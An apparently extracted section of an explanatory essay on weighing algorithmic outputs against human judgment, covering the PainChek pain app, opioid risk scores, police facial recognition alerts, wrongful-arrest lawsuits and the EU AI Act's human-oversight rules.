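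Two of the five authors, Kreshnik Hoti and Jeff Hughes, list PainChek as an affiliation. According to Dementia Australia, they began developing the tool in 2013 with Mustafa Atee, then their PhD student, and the three have written much of the research on it. The trial's registration, *PainChek® US Validation Nursing Home Study*, states that the company would train the raters and use the results to seek approval in the United States. These ties make an independent study more valuable, though they don't make the numbers wrong.

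In *Evaluation of the psychometric properties of PainChek in older general hospital patients*, Sampson, Davies and Vickerstaff (2025) studied 63 patients with dementia in two London hospitals, where staff often don't know how a patient usually behaves. None of the three authors lists an affiliation with PainChek. One researcher completed PainChek and the Abbey and PAINAD pain scales, while another completed PainChek independently.

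PainChek and Abbey scores at rest tended to rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.76, and Sampson and colleagues concluded that the app is valid and reliable. But the two scales put patients at the same pain level only 60% of the time. At rest, PainChek found no pain in 86% of assessments, compared with 57% on the Abbey scale and 60% on PAINAD. A correlation can be high even when one scale's cut-off for pain is too high, because it measures only whether the scores move together.

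The two researchers who used PainChek on the same patients at rest chose the same pain level 78% of the time. They would have agreed about 75% of the time if both had rated at random while still rating 86% of patients as free of pain. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.15, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa can be misleading when nearly everyone falls into one category, and an alternative measure gave 0.76. Few of the patients were in pain, so the study provides little evidence about whether two nurses would agree about patients who are.

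Six of the checklist items, such as whether the patient's sleep or routine has changed, require the rater to have known her for a week. Agreement between the two researchers rose from 78% to 87% when the team removed those items. A hospital nurse meeting a patient for the first time can't score them reliably. But they might be the best part of the score in a nursing home, where a nurse who has washed the patient every morning for a month can judge what has changed.

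### Why agreement cannot show who is right

Suppose 40 of 100 patients are in pain, and an observer using the Abbey scale detects 30 of them but misses ten who lie still and quiet. An app that gives the same answers as the observer agrees with the scale every time but misses the same ten patients. A better app that detects all 40 agrees with the scale in only 90 of the 100 cases. A study that used the scale as its reference standard would therefore rank the worse app higher.

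PainChek and Abbey also agree partly by design. Both score facial expression, vocal sounds and changes in behaviour, and Atee and colleagues explain that the developers chose PainChek's cut-offs because they agreed well with Abbey's levels. The figure of 92.7% for "no pain" describes how often two observers, one of them helped by software, reached the same level. It therefore doesn't mean that the app has a 92.7% chance of being right when it and the nurse disagree about the woman's hip.

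A patient's own rating, where one is available, is a better reference standard than a nurse's score because it measures what the patient feels much more directly. *Nociception and pain assessment during suctioning procedures in mechanically ventilated patients* compares such ratings in intensive care with a monitor of nociception, the nervous system's response to harmful stimuli. Patients on a ventilator can't speak, but some can point, and these patients gave their ratings on a picture of a thermometer with six faces. However, patients who can point may differ from those who are sedated or have severe dementia, who need the monitor most.

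The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved PainChek for nursing homes in October 2025 on the condition that it remain an aid. According to the order (FDA, 2025), falsely low scores could leave pain untreated, and falsely high scores could lead to inappropriate treatment. The label must include an instruction to interpret the output only in the context of all available clinical information. A nurse who sets aside a "no pain" score because of how the patient reacted to being moved is therefore using the app as the FDA intended.

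### Faces that software may misread

*SynPAIN* (2025) describes a set of computer-generated faces with and without expressions of pain. Its creators tested FaceReader, a commercial program, on these faces. The program failed to analyse 12.4% of the faces showing pain but only 1.2% of the neutral ones. Performance also varied with skin tone, age and gender. The creators suggest that developers have had few pictures of people in pain to train their software on.

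If real faces gave the same result, a failed scan would be evidence of pain, because it would be about 10 times as likely for a patient in pain as for one who wasn't. A nurse who read a failed scan as "nothing found" would instead take it as evidence that the patient was not in pain. But computer-generated faces may differ from real ones in ways that affect the software, so a hospital would have to count failed scans among its own patients before treating them as evidence of pain.

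A difference in pain scores between groups is hard to interpret, because lighter- and darker-skinned patients may differ in how much pain they have. *From Deception to Perception* (2025) proposes using deepfake techniques to change only the skin tone in a photograph. If the score changes while the expression stays the same, skin tone must be the cause. The same pictures can test human assessors, so a hospital could compare the bias of its nurses with that of its software. PainChek says that race did not affect its results in the US trial, but acknowledges that the residents were less diverse than the US population.

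PainChek's published accuracy doesn't apply to patients with limited facial movement. The US trial excluded residents who could not fully move their faces, and Babicova and colleagues also excluded people with Parkinson's disease, which can stiffen the face. If the software detects no movement in a paralysed face, the patient gets zero out of nine for the face, as though she were relaxed. Scoring the face by hand doesn't help because the carer sees the same immobile face. It would be safer to record the face as "not assessable" and not convert the remaining points into a pain level, since the cut-offs are based on all 42 items.

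In intensive care, illness and equipment can change how a patient's face looks. The most widely used formula for scoring facial pain, which combines movements of the brow, eyes, nose and upper lip, can transfer poorly to these patients. For this reason, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic pain assessment from facial action units in ICU patients*, recorded videos of 61 patients at rest, during daily care and during medical procedures. Even a relaxed face may score above zero. On the SynPAIN faces, a similar calculation gave neutral expressions an average of 2.9 points and expressions of pain an average of 6.7.

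One solution is to compare each patient's expression with their own baseline. Tarkhan, Bijani and colleagues (2026), in *Facial Expression-based Pain Detection*, tested such a system on 50 patients recovering from surgery. The comparison should stop the software from mistaking permanent wrinkles for a frown, but it only works if the patient was not in pain when the baseline was recorded. If a patient has had a sore hip for months, software calibrated to their usual face may treat the pain as normal.

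PainChek also sells an app in Australia for babies aged one to twelve months, according to Stockhead's *PainChek’s AI app set to transform pain detection beyond words*. Babies can't rate their own pain, so the app can't be checked against their ratings. Observer scales also have gaps. *Pain Pathophysiology and Assessment in Pediatric Critical Care* notes that researchers developed and tested one intensive-care scale only on children aged two or under, so a dispute about an older child would need a different scale.

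These studies mostly compare a system with an observer or a patient, and they don't test whether a clinician judges pain better after seeing the system's estimate. People comparing faces often adopt a system's wrong answer, which is a form of automation bias. A nurse who correctly suspects pain might likewise change their mind after seeing a low score. An experiment could ask nurses to judge pain in videos of patients whose own ratings are known, both before and after the nurses see the system's estimate.

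### When a model supported the patients

Disputes about pain also arise when a scan or X-ray seems too normal for the pain a patient reports. Radiologists grade knee arthritis from 0 to 4 on the Kellgren–Lawrence scale, which dates from the 1950s. Black patients in the United States report more knee pain on average than other patients with the same grade. The extra pain may come from something outside the knee, such as stress, or from damage inside the knee that the grade doesn't reflect.

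Pierson, Cutler and colleagues (2021), in *An algorithmic approach to reducing unexplained pain disparities in underserved populations*, tested the second explanation. They trained a neural network to predict patients' reported pain from knee X-rays, rather than to reproduce radiologists' grades. The gap in pain between Black and other patients shrank by 9% when they compared people with the same radiologist's grade, and by 43% when they compared people with the same prediction from the model.

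Much of the extra pain was therefore linked to something visible in the X-rays that the standard grade did not capture. Surgeons use the grade to help decide who gets a new knee, so this gap can affect treatment. A clinician who told these patients that their knees looked too healthy to hurt so much would often have been relying on a poor measure.

The model succeeded because its developers treated patients' reports as the reference standard. A network trained on radiologists' grades would have repeated the radiologists' omissions, and an app calibrated to the Abbey scale may repeat the omissions of that scale. But clinicians can't use the model to test whether a particular patient is telling the truth. It explained only a small part of the variation in pain between individuals and left more than half of the racial gap unexplained. A high prediction supports a patient's report, but a low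 one is only weak evidence against it, because many causes of pain don't appear on an X-ray.

Another objection is that a model might predict more pain for Black patients by inferring their race from the X-ray, without having found anything wrong with their knees. Other researchers have since found that software can often infer race this way. Knowing a patient's race would not help the model tell one Black patient's painful knee from another's healthy one, so a hospital can check for the problem by measuring the model's accuracy within each racial group.

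### Opioid risk scores

Opioid risk scores can have the opposite effect on a patient's credibility. NarxCare, made by the American company Bamboo Health, uses state records of controlled-drug prescriptions to give doctors and pharmacists scores from 0 to 999. The scores rise with factors such as the number of prescribers, the doses and overlapping prescriptions. One score estimates the risk of an overdose, but none measures pain.

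In 2021, the journalist Maia Szalavitz described in WIRED a woman with endometriosis, a painful disease, whose gynaecologist stopped treating her because of her score. The woman worked out that drugs she had collected for her dogs had probably raised it, since the vet's prescriptions were in her name.

A high score would be weak evidence against her being in pain even without the dogs. People in severe pain often need several doctors and high doses, so they may be more likely than others to have a high score. The likelihood ratio for "she is not in pain" in the odds calculation may well be below 1. The score may still be a good reason for caution about another opioid prescription, because a person in severe pain can also be at risk of an overdose.

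The philosopher Giorgia Pozzi argues that such scores can wrong patients as well as harm them. In *Testimonial injustice in medical machine learning* (2023), she builds on Miranda Fricker's idea of testimonial injustice, in which a hearer's prejudice leads them to give a speaker less credibility than she deserves. Pozzi reasons that a doctor needs the patient's account to understand her condition, but when a score conflicts with that account, the doctor may trust the score because it seems objective, and start to regard the patient as unreliable. Neither can usually see how the software produced the score, so the patient can't rebut it. In Pozzi's view, the doctor has then lowered the patient's credibility without good reason and excluded her from a decision about her own body.

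This can happen even when the doctor isn't prejudiced. If women, poor people or people with complex illnesses see more prescribers, a score based on how many prescribers a patient sees may count against them. The patient is also still wronged if she gets her medicine from someone else, because the first doctor treated her as an unreliable witness to her own pain.

In a 2023 reply from the perspective of psychiatry, George Gillett pointed out that the same worry applies to ordinary clinical practice. Doctors discounted patients' accounts long before they had software, and Gillett questioned whether an inaccurate clinician is better than an inaccurate model. This is a fair point, and a well-designed score might even protect a patient whose doctor distrusts her because of her race or clothes. But while the argument supports comparing the accuracy of scores and doctors at the same task, it doesn't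 justify using a forecast of overdose to decide whether someone is in pain.

Thomas Burns, in another reply that year, defended machine learning systems that developers have tested rigorously. Pozzi's complaint is weaker against a transparent and accurate score than against an opaque and careless one. Checking a patient's account is also not an injustice in itself, and a doctor sometimes has good reason to doubt it, for example when a patient denies having a prescription that the pharmacy confirms she collected. But even a perfect forecast of overdose would not show whether a patient is in pain. Bamboo Health itself warns against using its scores as the sole reason to refuse a drug.

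PainChek could create a similar wrong if staff used it on people who can speak for themselves. Staff might not believe a resident who says her shoulder hurts unless she also grimaces for the camera. Atee and colleagues report that PainChek's training materials include an instruction not to use it this way.

### What a clinician can do

If the patient can speak, the clinician should ask her about pain and treat her report of it as enough reason to look for a cause and offer relief, though it does not entitle her to a particular drug. If an opioid risk score is high, the doctor can check that the records are correct, tell the patient what they show, and discuss safer treatments, while still accepting that she is in pain. If she denies pain but winces when she stands up, it is worth asking again in different words. PainChek's users learn to ask about "pain, aching or soreness" because people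 differ in which of these words they use.

Some people with moderate or severe dementia can still say whether something hurts now, even if they could not describe the past five days. Missing hearing aids, an unfamiliar ward or a question in a second language can make a patient seem less able to report pain than she is.

When a patient cannot report pain at all, the clinician should first consider what might be causing it. The woman on the ward could have a fracture, so a doctor should examine her promptly, whatever the app shows. Relatives, like the nurse, may know how she normally moves. *The Critical Care Pain Observation Tool for Families (CPOT-Fam)* describes an intensive-care scale adapted for family members to rate the patient's facial expression, movements, muscle tension, and vocal sounds or response to the ventilator.

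If doubt remains, the clinician can try a painkiller and see whether it helps. The result is informative only if staff decide beforehand what they expect to change, such as the woman's stiffening when the nurse washes her. A doctor chooses a drug and dose that are safe for her. Paracetamol has an advantage over an opioid because it rarely causes drowsiness, which staff could mistake for relief. The same nurse should then repeat the same movement at about the time the drug should be working, and record any side effects.

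Suppose the nurse and doctor put the chance of pain at 50%, and that 70% of patients like her would relax after the drug if they were in pain and 35% if they were not. An improvement then doubles the odds and raises the chance to 67%. No improvement lowers it only to about 32%, because the drug may be too weak or the wrong kind for her pain. These figures are invented, but a single trial will rarely settle the matter. The evidence is stronger if she relaxes after several doses and stiffens again as each wears off.

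A fall of one PainChek level after one dose is weaker evidence, because the app often gives a different level when staff simply repeat the assessment. The nurse can learn more from the individual items. If the patient stops moaning and guarding but her score stays the same because she is now flushed and has slept badly, the dose could still have relieved her pain.

A patient's reports may vary because the pain does. A woman who says "no" in bed and "yes" on the way to the bathroom may be right both times, and averaging her answers would lose the most useful clue, that moving hurts. Staff should note the time, what she was doing and how they asked. They can then ask short questions about her pain at that moment, during the same activity on different days. If her answers still change while nothing else does, she may be confused or may not understand the question, and staff should give more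 weight to observation and to a trial of pain relief. A sudden change in how clearly she answers could also be a sign of delirium, which needs separate, urgent assessment.

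## Disputes over police stops and arrests

A constable who doubts a facial recognition alert has a few seconds to act before the passer-by disappears into the crowd, while a nurse who doubts a pain score can give a painkiller and check again an hour later. A detective who gets a name from a database search has days or weeks to check it, yet police in the United States have repeatedly arrested the wrong person after such a search.

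### Live alerts in London and South Wales

London's Metropolitan Police tested live facial recognition ten times between 2016 and 2019. Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray of the University of Essex attended the last six trials and published an independent report in 2019. When the system produced an alert, operators in a control room compared the passer-by's face with the watchlist photograph and decided whether the match was credible. If they thought it was, officers in the street tried to stop and identify the person. Fussey and Murray analysed 42 alerts.

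| What happened | Alerts |
|---|---|
| Operators judged the match not credible | 16 |
| Operators judged it credible, but officers lost the person in the crowd | 4 |
| Officers stopped the person, and he was someone else | 14 |
| Officers stopped the person, and the match was correct | 8 |

If all 16 rejections were right, the operators caught 16 of 30 known false alerts and raised the share of alerts that were correct from 21% to 36%. They were then only about twice as likely to judge a correct match credible as a false one (a likelihood ratio of about 2). But nobody could confirm the rejections, because officers don't stop people they have decided are the wrong ones, so some wanted people may have walked past.

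The Metropolitan Police objected to the report as negative and unbalanced, and put its own error rate at about one in 1,000. Both sides could be right, because the force counted false alerts per face scanned, while Fussey and Murray counted them per alert. A constable who has just received an alert needs the rate per alert. The rate per face scanned includes the thousands of people who walked past without triggering an alert, so it is little help in judging whether this one is false.

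Fussey and Murray also described a "presumption to intervene", in which officers in the street sometimes went after a person before the control room had finished reviewing the match. In a 2021 article on the London trials and similar ones in South Wales, Fussey, Davies and Innes argued that live facial recognition depends on police discretion throughout, since officers choose the watchlist, the location and whether to act on an alert. But the technology also changes how officers use that discretion. Officers used to notice something about a person before deciding to stop them, but after an alert the person is already a suspect when officers first look at them, and officers need a reason to let them go.

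### What an alert is worth now

The software has since improved, and the Metropolitan Police has raised its threshold. In the year to September 2025, the force scanned more than 3 million faces and reported 2,077 alerts, of which it classed ten, or about one in 208, as false. It made 962 arrests. Many other alerts led only to a conversation, partly because officers also use the watchlists to check that people such as sex offenders are complying with court conditions. Eight of the ten false alerts involved Black people. The force rightly considers ten cases too few to show a bias, but they are also too few to rule one out.

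These figures change what a constable should conclude when she judges that the passer-by is a different man. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that her judgement multiplies the odds of a false alert by eight. In the 2018–19 trials, it would have raised the chance of a false alert to about 97%. At the 2025 rate, it raises the chance to only about 4%. A constable who let people go on that judgement alone would release roughly 26 correctly identified people for every innocent one. The figure of ten false alerts depends on how the force classed people whose identity it never established, so the true error rate may be higher.

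A document can still outweigh the alert. Suppose three in ten wrongly identified people can show a passport, but only one in 1,000 correctly identified people can show a convincing one in another name. Even at the 2025 rate, a passport raises the chance that the alert is false to 59%, and to 92% if the constable also thinks the faces differ. So she should stop the man after a credible alert and ask who he is, but be ready to change her mind quickly.

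Shaun Thompson, a Black community worker, says officers who stopped him near London Bridge in February 2024 kept asking for his fingerprints after he had shown them identification, and threatened him with arrest. He and Silkie Carlo, who runs the campaign group Big Brother Watch, challenged the force's policy in the High Court, which heard the case in January 2026. They argued that the policy gave police too much freedom over where to put cameras and whom to look for. This argument does not address how much weight an officer should give an alert when the person has a passport.

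In 2020, in *R (Bridges) v South Wales Police*, the Court of Appeal ruled that the force's use of live facial recognition had been unlawful, partly because its rules left too much discretion to individual officers. The court also found that the force had not taken reasonable steps to check whether the software was biased by race or sex. The force's lawyers pointed out that an officer always checked a match before anyone acted on it. The judges did not accept this as a substitute for testing the software, because people also make mistakes in identifying faces.

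College of Policing guidance for forces in England and Wales requires an officer to assess an alert before deciding whether to approach someone. An officer may ask a person's name without suspecting them of anything, though the person generally doesn't have to answer. To arrest someone without a warrant, the officer needs reasonable grounds to suspect an offence and to believe that the arrest is necessary. Uncertainty about the person's name cannot replace reasonable suspicion of an offence.

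In December 2025 the government opened a consultation on a dedicated legal framework for police use of the technology. The next month it announced plans to increase the number of camera vans from ten to 50. If each van scans as many people as before and the error rate stays the same, false alerts will increase fivefold.

### Probable cause and the rule that a match is a lead

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution requires probable cause for an arrest. An officer has probable cause if the facts she knows would lead a reasonable and prudent person to believe that the suspect has committed a crime. The Supreme Court has refused to define probable cause as a percentage. The standard requires more than bare suspicion but much less evidence than a conviction, and an officer need not show that guilt is more likely than innocence.

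An officer sometimes makes this judgement herself in the street. If she applies for an arrest warrant, a judge decides, usually seeing only the evidence that she has put in a sworn statement called an affidavit. An officer who leaves out a suspect's alibi can therefore obtain a warrant that a fully informed judge would have refused.

If an officer made a false statement in a warrant affidavit deliberately or with reckless disregard for the truth, the court removes it and asks whether the rest still shows probable cause. The Supreme Court set out this test in *Franks v. Delaware* (1978). When an officer left out important facts, lower courts similarly add them and ask the same question. Several of the cases below depend on what a judge would have decided with a complete affidavit.

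Under the Justice Department's model policy for police forces, face search results are advisory. They are not a positive identification and don't establish probable cause without further investigation, according to Biometric Update's *Nevada facial recognition project draws scrutiny over privacy, police oversight*. Treating a match as only a lead limits what police may do with it, but the match still has some value as evidence. A detective who finds that the candidate's car was outside the shop at the time of the theft can consider both the match and the car's location as evidence. The extra evidence must come from something other than the face, because a search of a large database can return many convincing lookalikes.

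### Jason Killinger and the casino's match

Jason Killinger, a long-haul driver for UPS, visited the Peppermill casino in Reno, Nevada, during a break in September 2023. Its face recognition system matched him to a man the casino had banned for sleeping there. Security staff stopped him and called the police, who sent a new officer, Richard Jager.

Killinger had a Nevada driving licence that met the federal Real ID standard and showed his own name and photograph. He says he also offered a UPS pay stub and his vehicle registration. Our Town Reno's *City of Reno Now Faces Possible Liability over Mistake AI Based Casino* describes body camera footage in which Jager considers the possibility of a lookalike. But he told Killinger that a "reasonable and prudent person" would look at the software's result, the pictures and the licence, and conclude that they all showed one man with two names.

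His wording echoes the legal test for probable cause, but he had counted one resemblance three times. The system reported a match because Killinger looked like the banned man, and the photographs looked alike for the same reason. The licence photograph resembled them because it showed Killinger. None of this helped to establish whether Killinger was the banned man with a false licence or an innocent man with a real one.

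Jager also distrusted the licence because he thought Killinger's height differed by a couple of inches from the height printed on it, as Biometric Update's *Civil liberties groups join lawsuit over Reno PD reliance on third-party LFR* reports. Shoes could account for much of that difference. Jager also suspected that somebody at the Department of Motor Vehicles had helped Killinger obtain a false identity, though Killinger's offence was only falling asleep in a casino.

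The officer then phoned his supervisor, Sergeant Carl DeSantis. According to Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police*, DeSantis told him to arrest Killinger so that staff could identify him from his fingerprints. Asking a more senior colleague was sensible, but DeSantis had not seen Killinger or his documents and added no evidence of his own. Police also need probable cause before an arrest, so a later fingerprint check can't justify one. The fingerprints showed that Killinger had told the truth. He spent several hours in custody, much of that time in handcuffs, which he says injured his shoulder.

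Even if only about 10% of the casino's alerts were false, as its security director testified, the match was probably wrong once Killinger had shown his documents. If nine in ten innocent men would have a licence in their own name, and one in 100 banned men would carry a convincing false one, an innocent man would be 90 times as likely to have such a licence. Seeing the licence would then raise the chance of a false match from 10% to about 91%. A former security guard has sworn that closer to half of the alerts were false, in which case the licence would raise the chance to about 99%. The pay stub and registration would raise it further, but by less than if they were independent of the licence, because a man with a false identity might collect several matching documents.

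### What the officer and the city have said

Jager gave sworn pretrial testimony in January 2026. According to the amended complaint by Killinger's lawyers, Jager took full responsibility and testified that the arrest should never have happened, because a face recognition match needed corroboration and this one had none. He also acknowledged that he had received no training in facial recognition, according to This Is Reno (2026), a local news site. He has since attended a training session and says he would decide differently now.

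But Jager also testified that Reno officers customarily accepted matches from reputable businesses as identification, and that he had made as many as hundreds of similar arrests. His testimony matters to the case against the city because an American city is liable for an officer's constitutional violation only if the city's own policy, custom or failure to train him caused it.

In March 2026, federal judge Miranda Du allowed Killinger to add Reno as a defendant. Our Town Reno reports that she also granted Jager qualified immunity for the arrest. This doctrine protects officials from damages unless they violated a right that was already clearly established, so an officer can have immunity even if the arrest was unlawful. Claims against Jager for excessive force, malicious prosecution and fabricating evidence continued.

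In October 2026, Killinger's lawyers asked Du to find the city liable without a jury trial. Biometric Update's *Reno PD liability in facial recognition arrest lawsuit comes down to training* describes new evidence, including a review by a Reno detective, Monique Sheahan. A city prosecutor had asked her to look at the case because he couldn't confirm that Killinger was the banned man. She watched body camera footage of the man who had received the original trespass notice and saw that he was not Killinger. She also found no evidence of a conspiracy at the Department of Motor Vehicles. Court records show that someone in the police department ordered her not to write a report on her conclusion that the arrest was wrongful.

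In his statement, the former guard also says he saw up to a dozen false alerts a day with a similarity score of 100%, sometimes for people who looked nothing like the photograph. His estimate conflicts with the security director's, and no court has decided between them. If he is right, the system regularly gave false matches the same 100% score that impressed Jager.

In court filings, city lawyers have described the casino's software as so reliable that officers asked Peppermill to help them identify suspects. The police department declined to comment on the suit, according to IBTimes UK's *Innocent Man Sues City After AI Misidentification Leads to Arrest for Crime*, and the casino has settled with Killinger on undisclosed terms. His lawyers have hired a policing expert who argues that the arrest would have violated Nevada law even if Killinger had been the banned man.

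### Osorio's suit in Kentucky

Police in Florence, Kentucky, arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio for cheque fraud in 2024, and he spent time in jail. Prosecutors dropped the charges the next year, after he showed that he had not been at the bank when someone presented the cheque. He sued the detective, Ryan Kilmer, alleging that Kilmer had relied only on a face recognition match.

In November 2026, federal judge S. Chad Meredith refused to dismiss the suit. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that he wrote that the Constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI" that someone has committed a crime. He saw good reason to think that no judge would have issued the warrant if Kilmer had fully explained how he identified Osorio. He also denied Kilmer qualified immunity at this stage.

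A judge considering a motion to dismiss assumes that the plaintiff's factual claims are true and decides whether the alleged conduct would break the law, so Meredith has not found that Kilmer did what Osorio alleges. Kilmer denies wrongdoing and argued that Osorio had not shown a violation of clearly established law. He may still produce evidence that he did more than accept the match. According to the complaint, Florence police policy already treated a match as only a lead, so he may have broken his own department's rule.

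Du and Meredith ruled differently on immunity, but neither trial judge's ruling binds the other, and the facts differ. Jager was dealing with a man in person and had an instruction from his sergeant, while Kilmer was preparing a warrant application and could have asked the bank or Osorio more questions before any arrest.

### Why Porcha Woodruff lost

In August 2025, a federal judge in Michigan dismissed Porcha Woodruff's suit against a Detroit detective, although Woodruff was innocent of the carjacking for which police had arrested her. The *Amicus Curiae Brief of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026), filed in a later case in Ohio, quotes the judge's opinion that searches with current facial recognition systems "may be fundamentally unreliable".

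In Woodruff's case, unlike Osorio's, the victim picked her photograph from a line-up after the search, so the detective could point to a human witness as well as the software. American courts usually accept a witness's identification as probable cause unless the police have reason to doubt it.

In a brief supporting Woodruff, the ACLU (2024) argued that a line-up built on a face recognition result is inherently suggestive. If so, the detective did have reason to doubt the witness, even if the witness was sincere and unprompted. The dismissal shows how much a line-up can help police defend an arrest, so it matters whether the line-up adds any evidence.

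### The search warrant in Tolbert's case

Qeyeon Tolbert's case in Ohio is a murder prosecution, not a suit for wrongful arrest, and nobody has shown that the facial recognition search identified the wrong man. After a killing in Cleveland in February 2024, police obtained a nearby shop's video of a man who fitted the suspect's description. A state intelligence centre searched for his face with software from Clearview AI, whose database consists of photographs collected from the internet (ACLU of Ohio, *ACLU Ohio files amicus brief raising concerns about use facial recognition technology*).

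A detective then applied for a warrant to search Tolbert's home. He wrote in the affidavit that police had "received an identification" from the centre, and didn't mention face recognition. The results had included several people, and each page carried a warning to treat them as leads that needed independent verification. The trial court called the identification "admittedly unreliable" and excluded the evidence found in the search.

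The state appealed. The case was before Ohio's Eighth District Court of Appeals by April 2025, according to Biometric Update's *Ohio case could redefine legal standards for police use of facial recognition*, and was before that court again a year later. In its 2026 brief, the ACLU argued that the affidavit could not show probable cause without the supposed identification. The prosecution needs to persuade the court either that the detective did not deliberately or recklessly mislead the judge, or that the remaining facts were enough to show probable cause.

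Because of the word "identification", the judge did not know about the dispute, so she could not ask how good the image was, how many people the system had returned or why the detective had chosen Tolbert. The omission is a problem even if Tolbert is the killer, because a judge must assess the grounds for a search before police know what they will find.

### Robert Dillon and the evidence police set aside

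Robert Dillon is a crab fisherman from Fort Myers, Florida. In August 2024, police arrested him on suspicion of trying to lure a child away from a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, more than 300 miles from his home. Prosecutors later dropped the charges. The following account comes from the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026), which his lawyers filed that July, so it contains allegations rather than a court's findings.

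An officer had used his phone to photograph the restaurant's security footage on a computer screen. The face was partly in shadow and turned away from the camera. James Walters, a sergeant at the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office, ran a search and reported that Dillon was a "93% match on facial features". The percentage was a similarity score, not the probability that Dillon was the person in the footage. Dillon's lawyers believe that Walters did not tell the lead investigator, Scott O'Connell, how many candidates the search had returned or how close their scores were.

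O'Connell phoned Dillon the same day. Dillon said that he had never visited Jacksonville Beach and that he had a scar from his hairline to his nose. O'Connell replied that he was convinced Dillon was the suspect. He later asked for records from automatic number plate cameras, which showed neither of Dillon's vehicles in the county around the day of the crime. The restaurant's manager had also told O'Connell that the suspect was a regular customer.

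According to the complaint, none of this was in the warrant application. The denial alone was weak evidence of innocence, since a guilty man would probably deny the crime too. The camera records were somewhat stronger, but the cameras don't cover every road, and a man could travel in someone else's car. A scar might not show in a dark photograph of a screen, though O'Connell could have asked the manager whether the regular customer had one.

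Her statement that the man was a regular was much harder to reconcile with Dillon, who lives 300 miles away and is unlikely to have eaten often at that McDonald's. O'Connell could have looked for the man in older footage or asked the restaurant for payment records and mobile orders, but Dillon's lawyers believe he did neither.

### Why the line-up added little

In January 2024, another officer showed the manager six photographs, and she wrote that she was "100% percent sure" that Dillon was the man. She had worked on the night of the crime but was busy and did not hear everything the suspect said to the child. Police never showed the child the photographs.

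The manager believed she had seen the suspect in the restaurant several times, which could have made her a good witness, since people recognise familiar faces much better than strangers' faces. But if the man was a regular, he was almost certainly not Dillon, and if she was mistaken about that, there was less reason to trust her memory of his face. O'Connell used her choice of photograph but left out her belief that the man was a regular, which cast doubt on it.

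In a line-up, police usually surround the suspect's photograph with "fillers", people whom they know to be innocent and who resemble him. Dillon was in the line-up because the software had matched him to the man in the video, but police picked the fillers for their resemblance to Dillon. The fillers were therefore likely to look less like the man in the video than Dillon did, even though all six people were innocent. A witness who picks the closest likeness will tend to choose the person the software matched.

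In the experiment by Argueta and colleagues, a witness's choice multiplied the odds of a true match by less than three when the search had used the largest database. If there is a 7% chance that the candidate is the right man after a search and a human review, such a choice raises it to about 17%, provided that the witness and the reviewer don't make the same mistake. In Dillon's case, the warrant application described the man in the photograph as the same person Walters had identified by face recognition, as if the two results supported each other.

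Her certainty doesn't fix this, because she may have been sure only that Dillon was the closest likeness to the man she remembered. It would help to ask her for a description before she sees any photographs, and to choose fillers who resemble the man in the video as closely as the candidate does. But it is safest to find evidence that doesn't depend on appearance before holding a line-up.

After Robert Williams sued Detroit over a false match, a 2024 settlement restricted police use of face recognition leads for photo line-ups and arrests without independent evidence, according to Biometric Update. The ACLU reports that Detroit and Indiana now prohibit arrests based only on a search result followed by a line-up. Under such a rule, the search result and the manager's choice would not have been enough to arrest Dillon.

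### Two arrests across state lines

Jalil Richardson's arrest over a stolen car also followed a search by the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office. Officers had him extradited from North Carolina, and he spent nearly three months in jail before prosecutors dropped the charges in May 2026. The ACLU includes his case among those in which police used a line-up after a false match.

Angela Lipps, from Tennessee, spent about six months in custody over bank thefts in Fargo, North Dakota. A neighbouring force had run the face recognition search and passed the result to a Fargo detective, Lucas Heck. She has sued him and the city for $10 million. According to Biometric Update's *Police deny legal wrongdoing in arrest prompted by false facial recognition match*, they reply that the arrest may have been a mistake but did not violate her rights. They say investigators combined face recognition with other methods,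 and deny that Heck presented the match as a positive identification. The city admits it had no written policy on face recognition and gave its officers no in-house training.

In Fargo, much as in Dillon's and Tolbert's cases, one agency ran the search and another sought the warrant. Staff who run a search can see the quality of the image, the other candidates and their scores, but a detective who receives a single name may see none of these. The detective can't properly dispute the match unless the other agency sends the material behind it.

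### Matches that officers reject

The ACLU counted 15 publicly known wrongful arrests in the United States that followed false face recognition matches. This count can't give an error rate because nobody knows how many searches police ran or how many correct arrests resulted. It also leaves out people who never learned that police had used the software. In 2024, the Washington Post obtained records of more than 1,000 investigations that used face recognition and found that police routinely failed to tell defendants about it.

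Figures from Reno suggest how large the gap between known and actual wrongful arrests could be. Killinger's lawyers say casino records show that Peppermill's staff bring criminal charges against nearly 1,000 people a year. If 1% of those cases rested on a false match, that one casino would make about ten mistakes a year. Killinger is the only person from Reno on the list in ACLU of Georgia's *More than a dozen wrongful arrests due to police reliance on facial*.

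Lawsuits omit the cases in which operators rejected the system's candidate, which are just as important for judging operators. A detective who sees that the top candidate's ears don't match and closes the file has settled the dispute correctly, but she makes no arrest and nobody sues her. In 2020, Detroit's police chief estimated that the software would misidentify people about 96% of the time if officers used it alone. If that informal estimate was roughly right, his detectives must have rejected many wrong candidates. Lawsuits can't show whether they rejected 90% or 99% of them, or how many guilty people they also rejected.

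A police force could better estimate how often its detectives judge the recognition system's candidates correctly by recording their judgement of every candidate before they investigate further, then comparing it with fingerprints, alibis or later convictions. Those records would still be incomplete, because many crimes remain unsolved and detectives seldom check people they have ruled out. To learn how often detectives wrongly reject the right person, the force would have to investigate a random sample of rejected candidates, which would mean intruding on people its own officers believe are innocent.

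## What the law requires of human review

The American courts that heard these cases mostly applied the Fourth Amendment, which dates from 1791. Newer laws on AI, data protection and medical device approval, along with state and city rules for police, deal directly with human review of a system's output.

### The power to override

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act of 2024 requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, the category to which many of the Act's duties apply. According to the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the company that supplies a system must enable the person overseeing it to understand its limits, interpret its output and stop it. That person must also be able to disregard, override or reverse the output in any particular situation.

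The supplier can meet much of this duty through design, for example with a reject button and a clear explanation of the similarity score. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign the review to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Neither article specifies when a reviewer should reject a match.

Article 14 also requires that the overseer be able to remain aware of automation bias. Awareness alone may not help much, since the labels in Fysh and Bindemann's experiment swayed volunteers who had been told to ignore them.

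### Two people for a remote identification

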